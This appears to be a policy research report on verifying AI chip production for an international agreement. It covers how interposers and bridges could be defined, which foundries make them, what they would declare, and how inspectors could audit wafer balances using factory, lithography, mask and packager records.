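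A 14-reticle interposer is roughly the size of a compact disc, and only a few would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"), which replaces the round wafer with a square panel. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) reports a panel measuring 310 millimetres on each side, with pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. In July 2026 Wei said the company was still setting up the pilot line and the technology needed about another year to mature, according to UDN's *台積電CoPoS進度曝光*. He had told shareholders that larger-scale production was two or three years away, 聯合新聞網 reported.

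Panels will probably coexist with wafers for some time. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* that TSMC still considers CoWoS the better choice for the largest processors.

Other companies have picked different panel sizes. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging contractor, can handle panels of 510 by 515 millimetres and is aiming for mass production in mid-2027. It compares one of its processes to CoWoS-R and another to CoWoS-L, according to UDN's *國際半導體展 聚焦CoPoS和面板級封裝量產進展*. A TSMC panel has 1.36 times the area of a wafer and a Powertech panel has 3.7 times, so an inspector could not add one company's wafer count to another's panel count.

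### What analysts mean by a CoWoS wafer

Published capacity figures rarely separate full interposers, bridges and polymer interposers. DIGITIMES forecast worldwide capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging at 1.313 million wafers in 2026, with 28% of that for CoWoS-like processes at companies other than TSMC. The forecast counts 12-inch wafers, a unit that doesn't distinguish silicon interposer wafers from moulded ones because both have that diameter.

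DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and the share of CoWoS-L to rise to 75% in the last quarter. If that share refers to TSMC's wafers, about 66,000 would be discs of moulding compound. At most 22,000 would be silicon interposer wafers, and fewer if some were CoWoS-R.

An inspector who assumed that TSMC needed 88,000 silicon interposer wafers a month, and then audited every foundry that makes them, would find records of 22,000 or fewer and might wrongly conclude that three-quarters of the output was hidden. An inspector could also overcount by adding the silicon wafers that TSMC uses for bridges to the moulded wafers that receive them, which would count the same packages twice.

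Trade sources use "interposer" loosely, which makes it easy to count the wrong thing. TrendForce's explainer defines the chip-on-wafer step as bonding dies to a silicon interposer, but its next sentence gives TSMC's yields at 5.5 reticles, a size at which TSMC does not offer a full silicon interposer. Tom's Hardware likewise calls TSMC's planned 14-reticle structure an "interposer" without saying what it is made of, though its report that GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers for TSMC does refer to silicon. Any rule for declarations would need to define its unit by structure and material, because trade names do not reliably identify either.

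### Four rules for a declaration

An agreement could define the unit in at least four ways. The table lists who would have to report under each definition and when the industry's plans would undermine it.

| What companies declare | Who reports | When the rule starts to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full silicon interposers only | TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries from 2028, and any other foundry that makes them | Already failing, since CoWoS-L went into volume production in 2024 |
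| All passive silicon that joins dies, including bridges | The same foundries, Intel, and the suppliers of bridges to ASE, SPIL and Amkor | No fixed date. Active bridges and polymer interposers are outside it |
| Interposer wafers of any material, at the chip-on-wafer step | TSMC, ASE, SPIL, Amkor and the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor | First half of 2027, when EMIB accelerators are due, and late 2028 for panels |
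| Area of interposer shipped | The same packagers, product by product | 2027 for EMIB. Larger packages and panels do not affect it |

Counting only full silicon interposers would give the cleanest unit, because each package contains one, it can be identified under a microscope, and its layout indicates what it is for. The count would cover Hopper, the MI350 series and, if TrendForce is right, Maia 200.

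Based on DIGITIMES's figures, a count of only full silicon interposers would cover at most 45.4% of the accelerators shipped in 2027. The true share would be lower, because that figure also includes CoWoS-R, EMIB and the contractors' bridge packages. The count would miss the largest accelerators, so it would leave out a larger share of computing power than of accelerators. Companies could also avoid the rule by choosing the package they already prefer for their biggest products.

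Full interposers will remain in production for now, however. GlobalFoundries' contract with TSMC runs for five years, and TSMC may also buy interposers from UMC and from Vanguard, another Taiwanese foundry, as TrendForce reported in July 2026. A declaration of full interposers would still help inspectors check the CoWoS-S part of a larger account.

**Counting all passive silicon that joins dies** would add CoWoS-L, EMIB and the contractors' bridge packages, which together make up most of what the first rule misses. This rule should also keep working as packages get larger, since a designer who adds dies also adds bridges. It would work for packages made on panels too, provided they still contain silicon bridges.

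A count of bridges is difficult to convert into a count of packages. The test package of Hu and colleagues contained more than ten bridges, another design may need a different number, and the same bridge may go into an accelerator or a server processor. The declaration would have to list each bridge design, how many good ones the plant produced, and how many each product uses. Bridges are also small, finished parts that a company can store, so an auditor would need to check the stockroom as well as the production line.

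The word "passive" in the rule would exclude a bridge with even a few transistors in it. When TSMC introduced CoWoS-L, it said the bridge could be active or passive, depending on what the customer needed, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's Version of EMIB is 'LSI'*. Dropping the word would make the rule too broad, because it would then count dies that join other dies but are part of the processor. In the MI455X, for example, four compute dies sit on top of each of two larger dies that hold cache and internal connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

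TSMC can also place stand-alone capacitor dies in a CoWoS-L interposer. They come from a similar process but do not connect anything, so the definition would need to exclude them.

**Interposer wafers at the chip-on-wafer step.** The packager would declare every wafer that receives dies, whether silicon, moulding compound or polymer. The total would include CoWoS-S, CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R, along with the contractors' equivalents. This is also the closest match to what analysts already count, so an outsider could compare the declared total with published estimates.

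An inspector at this step can also see what the product is, without working it out from the wiring, because the processor dies and HBM stacks are on the wafer. This matters because the lines also package chips other than accelerators. Besides Venice and Vera, DIGITIMES expected the packaging of Apple's A20, a phone chip, to add to demand for chip-on-wafer capacity. The form would need a separate entry for wafers that carry HBM.

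Under this rule, UMC and GlobalFoundries would no longer have to report unless the agreement kept them for cross-checking, while ASE, SPIL and Amkor would have to start. Including these contractors is important because TSMC was expected to send some of its CoWoS-L chip-on-wafer work to ASE, as its own lines were so full, TrendForce reported.

EMIB is the more serious gap, because Intel attaches dies to a substrate and has no interposer wafer to declare. If Amazon and Google adopt EMIB on the schedules analysts expect, the rule would miss some of their accelerators within two years. Panels are easier to cover. The drafters could write "wafer or panel" from the start and require the dimensions.

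Measuring the area of interposer shipped captures growth in package size, which package and wafer counts hide. A company that replaced 1,000 packages of 3.3 reticles with 236 packages of 14 reticles would ship about the same interposer area, but its package count would fall by more than three-quarters. Area also works for both wafers and panels.

The agreement would have to state the area in square millimetres. TSMC's engineers use a reticle of 830 square millimetres and Tom's Hardware uses 858, so "14 reticles" could mean 11,620 or 12,012 square millimetres. The agreement would also have to distinguish the area that enters production from the area in finished packages, which is smaller because of edge waste and faulty pieces.

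Interposer area is a poor measure of performance. A three-reticle interposer has about 0.38 reticles of area per HBM stack, and a 14-reticle one has 0.70, so the same area carries roughly half as many stacks. Each stack is also getting faster, and designers are placing compute dies on top of one another. TSMC claims that its largest packages in 2029 will have 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package from 2024, while the largest CoWoS-L interposer grows only about fourfold over those years. The 48-fold figure is inflated because TSMC's 2024 example uses an older manufacturing process than Nvidia's chips of that year did. But most of the increase will still come from denser chips and stacking, which an area count would miss.

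An EMIB package would have zero interposer area under a literal reading. The drafters could instead count the area the dies occupy, whatever lies beneath them. Intel already gives the size of its EMIB-T systems in reticles.

A workable rule would probably combine parts of these. Packagers could declare every package that contains HBM when its dies go onto their base, whether a wafer, a panel or a substrate, along with its area and number of HBM stacks. Foundries would separately declare the interposers and bridges they deliver, and an auditor could compare those deliveries with what the packagers used. The rule would then cover Intel from the first EMIB accelerator. The drawback is that packagers would have to disclose their customers' products in some detail, and silicon interposers would become a check on the main count.

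## Which plants make interposers, and what is known of their output

An agreement that required foundries to declare their interposers and bridges would first need a list of those foundries. Public sources are good enough for a first list of names, but much worse on quantities. UMC appears to be the only foundry with a published monthly figure for interposers, and journalists have repeated that figure since 2023.

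### TSMC

TSMC is the largest maker of interposers, and its output is the hardest to establish. It uses its interposers in its own packages, so it has no sales of them to report, and press coverage concentrates on its packaging plants. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, report that the company is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in Taibao. Analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* expect most of the growth in its packaging capacity up to 2028 to come from Arizona and from a Taiwanese site called AP7.

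TSMC attaches dies at these sites. It makes the interposer wafers at a chip plant, which a list of packaging sites does not identify. An inspector would have to ask TSMC which of its plants etch and wire interposers, and whether the work moves between them.

The volume is just as uncertain. The earlier estimate of at most 22,000 full silicon interposer wafers a month at the end of 2026 assumed a total CoWoS capacity of 88,000. Institutional investors cited by TrendForce expect 140,000, a quarter of which would be 35,000. Both interposer figures are upper limits, because some of that quarter will be CoWoS-R.

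### UMC

UMC has worked on interposers since at least 2012, and in 2023 it was the main alternative to TSMC. That August it said its capacity was 3,000 wafers a month and that it would double this at its Singapore plant. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Establishes Non-TSMC CoWoS Supply Chain, UMC Doubles Interposer Capacity* (2023) expected the new capacity to start up over the next six to nine months, in the first quarter of 2024 at the earliest. Industry sources claimed that UMC would later expand to 10,000 wafers a month. UMC did not confirm that figure, but it did not rule out further growth.

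In October 2026, 聯合新聞網 reported that UMC was expanding from 3,000 wafers a month to 6,000, the same expansion that was reported as under way three years earlier. The outlet repeated the figures later that month. *台积电20亿美元硅中介层大单交给格罗方德，CoWoS关键组件首次转由美国生产*, an article by 董, also gives them in nearly identical words, so the three reports probably share one origin and shouldn't count as three confirmations.

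UMC may have postponed the expansion when Nvidia, the customer behind the 2023 plan, moved its newer accelerators to CoWoS-L. It may have added the capacity, used it for other products and now be starting again. Or the journalists may have reused an old figure, in which case UMC could have been running at 6,000 since 2024. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, and an extra 3,000 wafers would be about a seventh of the 22,000 that TSMC might be making.

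UMC also makes the silicon bridges for Intel's EMIB packages at 300-millimetre plants in Taiwan and Singapore, according to an August 2026 report by 聯合新聞網. No public figure exists for bridge output, and it is unclear whether the bridges use part of the 3,000 wafers or are additional. A register would need separate entries for bridges and interposers at each site, and a category for active interposers, which several of UMC's customers are now testing.

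### VSMC in Singapore

The newest plant on the list belongs to VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (VSMC), a joint venture owned 60% by Vanguard and 40% by the Dutch chipmaker NXP. It opened in Tampines, Singapore, on 28 September 2026, after producing a first sample lot, according to The Straits Times' *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first plant in Singapore, to create 1,600 jobs*.

Interposers were a late addition. Vanguard announced them to investors in May 2026, and the Taiwanese news site NOWnews reported how the arrangement works:

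- A customer supplies the machines and keeps ownership of them.
- Vanguard takes the customer's order and subcontracts it to VSMC.
- VSMC makes the wafers with technology of the 30- to 40-nanometre class, which TSMC licenses and transfers to it.
- Volume production starts in the first quarter of 2027.

NOWnews did not name the customer. TSMC is the most likely candidate because it owns about 19% of Vanguard. DIGITIMES's *News tagged interposer* also lists a May 2026 story about TSMC's support for the line, though "support" could refer only to the licence.

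VSMC expects to process 44,000 wafers a month by 2029, and customers have already booked all of that capacity under long-term contracts. The total covers power-management, analogue and mixed-signal chips as well as interposers, and Vanguard has not published the split. Counting all 44,000 as interposer wafers would put VSMC's output at twice what TSMC may be making now.

Because the customer bought the interposer tools, a verifier would not find them in VSMC's own purchase records. But the customer has a reason to track what its machines produce, which would give the verifier a second set of records.

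### GlobalFoundries in New York

GlobalFoundries (2026) announced on 8 October 2026 that it would add capacity at its plant in Malta, New York, to make silicon interposers for TSMC. It called this the first American source of such interposers and said they would include deep trench capacitors. Production will begin to increase in the first half of 2028. The agreement has an initial term of five years and allows for expansion.

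The announcement gives no price. Tom's Hardware values the contract at $2 billion and notes that the companies have not disclosed the number of wafers, the investment or what the $2 billion pays for.

The published $2 billion price of GlobalFoundries' contract is not enough to tell whether the plant will be roughly the size of UMC's interposer business or larger than TSMC's present output. Spread evenly over five years, $2 billion is about $33 million a month, which would buy about 6,700 interposer wafers a month at $5,000 each or about 16,700 at $2,000. These wafer prices are only illustrations. If the five years run from the signing, GlobalFoundries would have about three and a half years of production in which to earn the money, and the range would rise to between 9,500 and 23,800 wafers a month. Some of the $2 billion may also pay for equipment, which would lower these figures.

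三立新聞網's *台積釋20億鎂大單給格羅方德 影響評估曝* explains the order as a way for TSMC to relieve its own shortage of mature-node capacity. Interposers take up time on older production lines that could be making something else, so a company short of those lines has to find them elsewhere.

The interposers' destination is also unclear. Tom's Hardware understands that they are for CoWoS-S and does not know whether GlobalFoundries will also supply CoWoS-L. TSMC plans to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029, and Amkor expects to open a packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona, in early 2028. Tom's Hardware infers from GlobalFoundries' phrase "trusted U.S. manufacturing footprint" that the interposers are mainly for packages built in America. The companies have not said so, and until they do, an inspector can't know whether wafers leaving Malta should arrive in Arizona or Taiwan.

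### Powerchip, Intel and Samsung

According to DIGITIMES, Powerchip launched a plant at Tongluo, in central Taiwan, in November 2024 with equipment for making interposers. It completed the sale of the plant in March 2026, as part of a wider partnership with the memory maker Micron that 聯合新聞網 describes. Powerchip now plans to expand interposer production at its existing P3 plant. Inspectors using a 2025 list of interposer plants would therefore go to a site that Powerchip no longer owns.

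Powerchip has exhibited interposers but has not published an output figure. Some of its other work resembles interposer production. It is Intel's only supplier of silicon capacitors for EMIB, and customers have booked nearly all of that capacity. It also processes HBM wafers for Micron in Hsinchu. Deep trenches or TSVs at a Powerchip plant would therefore be weak evidence of interposer production.

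Intel belongs on the list mainly as a packager, since UMC makes its bridges. Analysts quoted by 聯合新聞網 put Intel's EMIB-T capacity at 15,000 to 20,000 "CoWoS-equivalent" wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The converted figures may help compare Intel with TSMC, but an inspector could not count CoWoS-equivalent wafers at an Intel plant.

Samsung's interposer production is the least clear of the three. *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a report from the Chinese broker Huaan Securities, lists Samsung with TSMC and Intel among the leading manufacturers competing in this kind of packaging. DIGITIMES reported in March 2025 that Samsung had begun to develop glass interposers to replace expensive silicon ones. Neither source gives a plant or a production volume for Samsung.

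### Mainland China

The best-documented Chinese maker is SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微), which operates in Jiangyin, near Shanghai. SMIC, China's largest foundry, founded it with the packaging contractor JCET and sold its 55.87% stake in 2021 for $397 million. SJ Semiconductor has since listed its shares in Shanghai, so it must publish regular accounts.

盛合晶微's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), describes three kinds of package that parallel TSMC's. The version with a silicon interposer is in large-scale production, the polymer version is in small trial runs, and the company has validated the full process for the version with silicon bridges. The company can stitch several masks together to make silicon interposers of about three reticles, close to TSMC's maximum of 3.3. It has also developed a process for six-reticle packages with silicon bridges, but customers have yet to adopt it.

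SJ Semiconductor tells investors that it is not a technological generation behind the world's leaders. The claim is plausible for interposer size, but size does not indicate yield, and the company has an incentive to present itself favorably.

A consultancy cited in SJ Semiconductor's prospectus estimated that the company earned about 85% of mainland China's 2024 revenue from 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer or bridges. By that estimate, other companies earned the rest, so a verifier would need their names too.

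Its revenue from multi-chip packaging gives some idea of the trend. According to 陈 and 李, this revenue rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion in 2024, and reached 1.78 billion in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it grew by only 2.6%. The company mentioned a tight supply of core materials for multi-chip packaging in China but did not name them, so the shortage could be in HBM, interposers, substrates or something else.

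Wafer output cannot be calculated from the accounts. One expansion project should add 16,000 wafers a month, but that total covers several kinds of multi-chip packaging, some of which use no silicon interposer. In 2026 the company started building two more plants, one in Jiangyin in May and one in Shanghai's Lingang district in June. The Lingang plant is for stacking dies.

It is not certain who makes SJ Semiconductor's interposer wafers. The half-year report describes etching and filling TSVs as a basic step in the company's line of work, and the stitching suggests that it does at least some of the wiring. But the company makes its money processing wafers that customers send it, and its description of the interposer platform begins with exposing vias that are already in the wafer. A Chinese foundry could have made those vias. SMIC and Wuhan Xinxin are the obvious candidates because they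 run mature 300-millimetre lines, but this is an inference from their equipment, and neither appears to have published an interposer capacity. An audit of SJ Semiconductor's incoming wafers would settle the question faster than searching filings.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SJ Semiconductor on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it goods covered by US export controls. The company is now testing Chinese equipment and materials to replace imports. The more imports it replaces, the less analysts will be able to infer about its capacity from foreign suppliers' sales records.

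### A first register

The table lists what a verifier could enter today. Capacities are in wafers a month.

| Maker and site | Product | Published capacity | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, plants not identified | Full interposers and bridges | None. At most 22,000 to 35,000 full interposer wafers at the end of 2026, by inference | 2012 | TrendForce for the upper total |
| UMC, Taiwan and Singapore | Full interposers, and bridges for Intel | 3,000, "rising to 6,000" since 2023. None for bridges | Shipping now | TrendForce, 聯合新聞網 |
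| VSMC, Singapore | Interposers, with other chips | None for interposers. 44,000 for all products by 2029 | First quarter of 2027 | NOWnews, The Straits Times |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | Full interposers with capacitors | None. A contract worth $2 billion | First half of 2028 | GlobalFoundries, Tom's Hardware |
| Powerchip, P3 plant, Taiwan | Interposers | None | No date | 聯合新聞網 |
| Intel | EMIB packages, with bridges from UMC | Only "CoWoS-equivalent" estimates | EMIB-T in 2027 | 聯合新聞網, 聯合新聞網 |
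| Samsung, plant not identified | 2.5D packages, and glass interposers in development | None | No date | 陈 and 李, DIGITIMES |
| SJ Semiconductor, Jiangyin | Packages with silicon interposers, possibly including the interposers themselves | None for interposers. 16,000 planned for several package types | Shipping now | 陈 and 李, 盛合晶微 |

Most of the start dates are reliable, because a company that announces a plant to investors has to explain any delay to them. But foundries have no obligation to break down their capacity by product, and a customer may not want competitors to know how many interposers it has ordered. The empty capacity cells are unlikely to be filled unless an agreement requires disclosure.

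### From the foundry to the packager

Until recently, TSMC did nearly all of the chip-on-wafer step for CoWoS itself and sent much of the later substrate assembly to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, which worked under its licences. Li reported in *TSMC's go-to partner for AI demand* (October 2024) that SPIL and Amkor had also taken on some chip-on-wafer work, though in small amounts. In March 2026, Zeng wrote in *Foundry 2.0*, for the research firm IDC, that substrate assembly and wafer testing were still driving ASE's growth and that packaging of the whole product would come later.

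That began to change in the summer. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) cites a report by the Korean newspaper ETNews that TSMC has decided to send far more of the chip-on-wafer step to ASE and other contractors. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* likewise describes the outsourced work as a significant part of TSMC's core packaging.

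These reports rely on unnamed sources and are hard to reconcile with what TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July. According to 聯合新聞網, he said TSMC was concentrating on the front end of advanced packaging, which includes the chip-on-wafer step, and would welcome other companies at the back end. ETNews does offer some physical evidence, since contractors are ordering machines that cut wafers and bond dies. They would have less need for new interposer bonding lines if they only assembled substrates. The shift is probably real, but its size is unknown.

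Equipment suppliers cited by TrendForce projected that ASE's CoWoS capacity would more than triple, to between 20,000 and 25,000 wafers a month. Most of the products TSMC had outsourced by then had simpler redistribution layers. Inspectors might therefore find TSMC's most complicated packages still at TSMC and the simpler ones spread among its contractors.

A second route avoids TSMC's packaging lines. Some large chip designers want to buy processor wafers from TSMC and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL for all the packaging. AMD is among the customers backing the idea, and ASE and SPIL have set aside part of their 2026 investment for their own chip-on-wafer lines, according to a report by the Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily, summarised by TrendForce. TSMC would know how many processor wafers it had sold to AMD but not how many accelerators were made from them.

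For that route, 聯合新聞網 names UMC and Vanguard as interposer suppliers to the companies outside TSMC's camp. Interposers are an established business for UMC. Vanguard's role is harder to reconcile with the arrangement at VSMC. If TSMC owns the machines there, VSMC can hardly use them to supply ASE without TSMC's consent. If another customer owns them, TSMC has licensed its technology to a plant that helps its rivals. A register should record which customer ordered each wafer, since the same foundry may supply both camps.

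In August 2026, 聯合新聞網 reported rumours that an Intel plant in Malaysia was taking over some of the later packaging work for a customer it shares with TSMC. The evidence is trade data, in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found that about $1.3 billion worth of HBM had gone to Malaysia while shipments to Taiwan had fallen below $3 billion. Industry analysts reasoned that only Intel's plant could put so much memory into packages there. Customs figures do not show who used the memory or for what. Still, outsiders can check them, and here they pointed to a site that a list of interposer makers would have missed.

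### Whether there are still few makers to watch

When Nvidia looked for an alternative to TSMC in 2023, UMC was the only other interposer foundry available. By 2028, at least four foundries outside mainland China should be making interposers, in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States, and Powerchip would be a fifth. SJ Semiconductor or its suppliers add at least one more in China. If each company runs one to three relevant plants, there would be roughly ten to fifteen in total, few enough for inspectors to visit.

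The number of governments matters more. An agreement between only Taiwan and the United States would leave out VSMC and part of UMC's output, which are in Singapore. It would also leave out SJ Semiconductor in China, which can already make interposers close to TSMC's maximum size. TSMC's near-monopoly would have allowed an inspection system to start with one company and the consent of one government, but that option is disappearing.

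TSMC is still involved in much of the new capacity. GlobalFoundries will work as its subcontractor and will have to match its design rules and tests, and VSMC uses TSMC's technology. Inspectors could compare what TSMC ordered from GlobalFoundries with what GlobalFoundries delivered. They could not make this comparison for the interposers that UMC sells to contractors, or for anything SJ Semiconductor makes, so those plants would deserve more of their time.

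Outsourcing makes interposer output easier to verify in one respect, because two companies hold records of the same delivery. An interposer wafer that TSMC makes for its own packaging line only moves between departments, whereas GlobalFoundries has to invoice TSMC and ship the wafer. If the wafer goes to Taiwan, American and Taiwanese customs will both record it as well. A false declaration would require both companies to lie.

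The list will probably keep growing. Vanguard is considering a second plant in Singapore. Nvidia has shown a prototype that moves the optical parts of a package onto a larger interposer, which would also replace the organic substrate, according to 聯合新聞網. If it reaches production, each accelerator will need more interposer area and more foundries will want the work. DIGITIMES has also reported glass interposers in development at Rapidus, Japan's state-backed chipmaker, and at LG Display, a screen maker that a verifier would miss by searching only chip foundries.

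Existing lines may also change customers. The machines in Malta will still be able to make interposers after GlobalFoundries' contract with TSMC ends. Tom's Hardware notes that the two companies have not explained who will own the methods developed there. If GlobalFoundries can keep using those methods, it could sell interposers to any packager, and TSMC's orders would no longer account for the plant's output.

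## Declaring and auditing output at a known plant

Once a foundry is on the register, inspectors have to establish how many interposers it makes and where they go. Published plans for monitoring chip production contain most of the methods inspectors would need, but these plans were written for processors and memory, so some of the methods fit interposers badly.

### What the proposals ask of packaging plants

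Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers chip production and names packaging among the steps to monitor. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would track every AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared data centre. If the agency could not track chips at a plant, the plant would have to stop making them until tracking was possible. A plant that closed or switched to other products would stay under monitoring until the agency had overseen the change. If this rule covered interposers, it would have applied to Powerchip's sale of its Tongluo plant in March 2026. The agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, could also cap yearly chip output, so that no country could build up spare capacity and race ahead after leaving the agreement.

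The draft's controls on chipmaking equipment include tools for advanced packaging, but its coverage of interposers is less clear. An interposer is not an AI chip, and the draft's broader category of "advanced" chips includes only those made on a 28-nanometre process or a newer one, which excludes UMC's 65-nanometre-class wiring. Unless the unwritten annex names interposers, a foundry could probably sell them to a country outside the agreement without telling anyone.

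Scher and colleagues say that monitoring existing chip production is "quite feasible". Their reasons, such as the small number of plants that can make advanced processors, do not apply to interposers.

Scher and Thiergart propose that companies register their production plants and keep chain-of-custody records, which document each transfer and period of storage as a component moves through the supply chain. Inspectors would visit chip plants, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of these inspections as high, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think governments could introduce them in less than a year. They have low confidence in these ratings, which assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

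Their measures for tracking AI chips do not list packaging plants separately, although chain-of-custody records would follow components into those plants. They are less optimistic about tracking raw materials, which they think would take one to three years, and they doubt that the materials are specific enough to AI. For example, a foundry can use the same blank silicon wafer for an interposer or a power-management chip.

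Under Koopmanschap and Barten's approach, inspectors would follow each chip through a series of stages, including packaging. They expect such tracking to be sufficient today, partly because TSMC dominates CoWoS production. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the handful of plants involved. The argument about CoWoS will weaken if TSMC sends more work to contractors and if Amazon and Google adopt EMIB as analysts expect. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial objections or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

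*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests a quick estimate of a plant's maximum output, based on its floor area and number of lithography machines. This works for advanced processors, which need scarce and expensive machines, but hardly at all for interposers. ASML's XT:260 can process 270 wafers an hour. If an interposer's wiring takes nine patterns, one machine could finish the wiring on 30 wafers an hour, or 21,600 in a 30-day month. That is seven times the capacity UMC has published. A real machine would manage less, because it stops for maintenance and has to print the vias and pads too. Even so, a plant with a single XT:260 could claim almost any output. Etching the deep vias and filling them with copper are probably slower, so the number of etching and plating machines would give a tighter limit.

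### What the foundry would declare

Under the draft agreement, governments would update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days. A foundry can probably start and finish an interposer wafer within that time, so a monthly declaration would suit interposers better. The table shows a completed form for a hypothetical plant that makes one product and starts 3,000 wafers a month, the same as UMC's published capacity.

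| Line | Example entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Product A, full silicon interposer | Separates interposers from bridges and other parts |
| Interposer area | 50 by 50 millimetres, 21 to a wafer | Links wafers to interposers |
| Layers | Five copper layers, vias, no capacitors | Lets inspectors compare a sample with the declaration |
| Mask-set identifiers | Serial numbers of 36 wiring masks, plus those for vias and pads | Ties the product to one design |
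| Wafer starts | 3,000 wafers in 120 lots | Opens the account |
| Scrap | 90 wafers, with the production step and reason for each | Explains wafers that never shipped |
| Dies shipped | 59,850 interposers on 2,850 wafers, about 46,600 of them good | Gives the packager's maximum supply |
| Receiving plant | Name, address and shipment numbers | Tells inspectors where to look for the same wafers |

A lot is a group of up to 25 wafers that travel through the plant together in one box. The figure for good interposers assumes the same illustrative defect rate as before, which means about 78% of interposers this size work.

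The declaration form needs to define "dies shipped", because an interposer wafer usually leaves the foundry whole. The foundry should report the number of interposers on the wafers it ships and provide a map of each wafer that marks the faulty interposers. A foundry making silicon bridges could use the same form, but it may cut up and test the wafers before delivery, so it would also have to report any loose bridges in storage. Foundries should have to fill in the form whether or not the wafers carry transistors.

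Mask-set identifiers are probably the most useful line in the declaration, because a set of masks can print only one design, whereas the foundry can give a product any name it likes. If the foundry revises the design, it has to order new masks, and the next declaration will list new identifiers. The entry for the receiving plant matters most when that plant is outside the agreement, because inspectors cannot follow the wafers there.

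For the packager, the equivalent form would list packages that contain HBM, and inspectors would compare the two.

### Balancing the wafers

In an audit, inspectors first check that the wafers on site at the beginning of the month, plus those the foundry started, equal the total of those it shipped, scrapped and still had on site at the end. In the table, the opening stock, starts, shipments and scrap come from the foundry's records, and the closing stock is the inspectors' own count.

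| | Wafers |
|---|---|
| On site on the first day | 4,200 |
| Started during the month | 3,000 |
| **Total to account for** | **7,200** |
| Shipped | 2,850 |
| Scrapped | 90 |
| On site on the last day | 4,200 |
| **Total found** | **7,140** |
| **Missing** | **60** |

Sixty missing wafers would carry 1,260 interposers, of which about 980 would work. Nuclear inspectors call a difference between recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for". They expect small differences at plants that handle powders and liquids, because no scale or sampling method is exact. Wafers are individually numbered, so the difference here should be zero, and the foundry should have to explain every missing wafer.

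The draft agreement is a reason to insist on zero missing wafers, because it would allow groups of accelerators equivalent to as many as 16 H100s to stay outside monitored buildings. One missing wafer in this example would supply about 16 working interposers, which could be enough for a group at that limit if each accelerator matched an H100.

Inspectors also need to account for the blank wafers. The blanks in stock at the start of the month, plus deliveries, should equal the blanks left at the end plus every wafer that entered production. This account has to cover the whole plant. VSMC, for example, will probably make mostly other products, and a foundry like it could record 60 blanks used for interposers under one of those products, leaving the interposer account balanced. To detect this, inspectors would need only the monthly totals for the other products.

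Chip plants regularly run test wafers, which never become products, to check that the machines are working. They also strip and repolish some used wafers to run them again. An interposer could in principle be made on a repolished wafer because it needs no transistors. The balance should therefore include test wafers and count each repolished wafer as a new delivery.

Scrap and stock are the weakest entries, since those wafers have not gone to a customer. The draft agreement already has a rule for broken AI chips that would work for scrap. Owners would have to treat a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the Coalition Technical Body had overseen and certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. Ninety wafers fit in four boxes, so an interposer foundry could keep its scrap in a locked store until an inspector had counted and crushed it.

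For finished stock, inspectors could borrow a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Baker explains that the IAEA stores material in containers that show any tampering, or monitors it with cameras. If nobody has opened the container or entered the room, the last count is still valid, and inspectors can come less often. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and more than 1,400 cameras in use at nuclear sites.

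### Checking the balance against other records

The balance could still add up if the foundry falsified both the starts and the shipments, so inspectors need records that the plant keeps for its own purposes.

A modern chip plant runs on factory software that records the route of every lot, including which machine processed it, when, and how many wafers it contained. Engineers use these records to trace faults, so the company needs them to be accurate. To hide wafers from the software, the plant would have to process them without records for tracing faults or keep a second set of records.

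Lithography machines keep their own logs of exposures. Suppose the foundry prints each interposer on the example form in four quarters. A wafer holds 21 interposers, so each wiring pattern takes 84 exposures and all nine take 756. Over time, every 3,000 wafers should add about 2.27 million exposures to the logs. If the logs showed 2.72 million, the plant had probably printed 3,600 wafers. A small excess would be normal, because engineers sometimes strip a badly aligned pattern and print it again, and the factory software should show the repeat. A large-field machine such as the XT:260 would need only 189 exposures per wafer, so inspectors have to know which machine printed the wafers.

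Mask records come partly from outside the production line, because a mask maker or the foundry's own mask department records each mask it delivers. If delivered masks are missing from the declarations, the foundry either has an undeclared product or ordered a spare set. Inspectors can ask to see the masks and check whether they are still in storage.

The packaging plant keeps the fourth record, logging each lot on arrival and noting which interposers it used and which it rejected. Matching shipments lot by lot accounts for wafers still in transit at the end of the month. When TSMC supplies its own packaging lines, it keeps both sets of records, so inspectors would have to watch the handover or seal the boxes before they left the chip plant.

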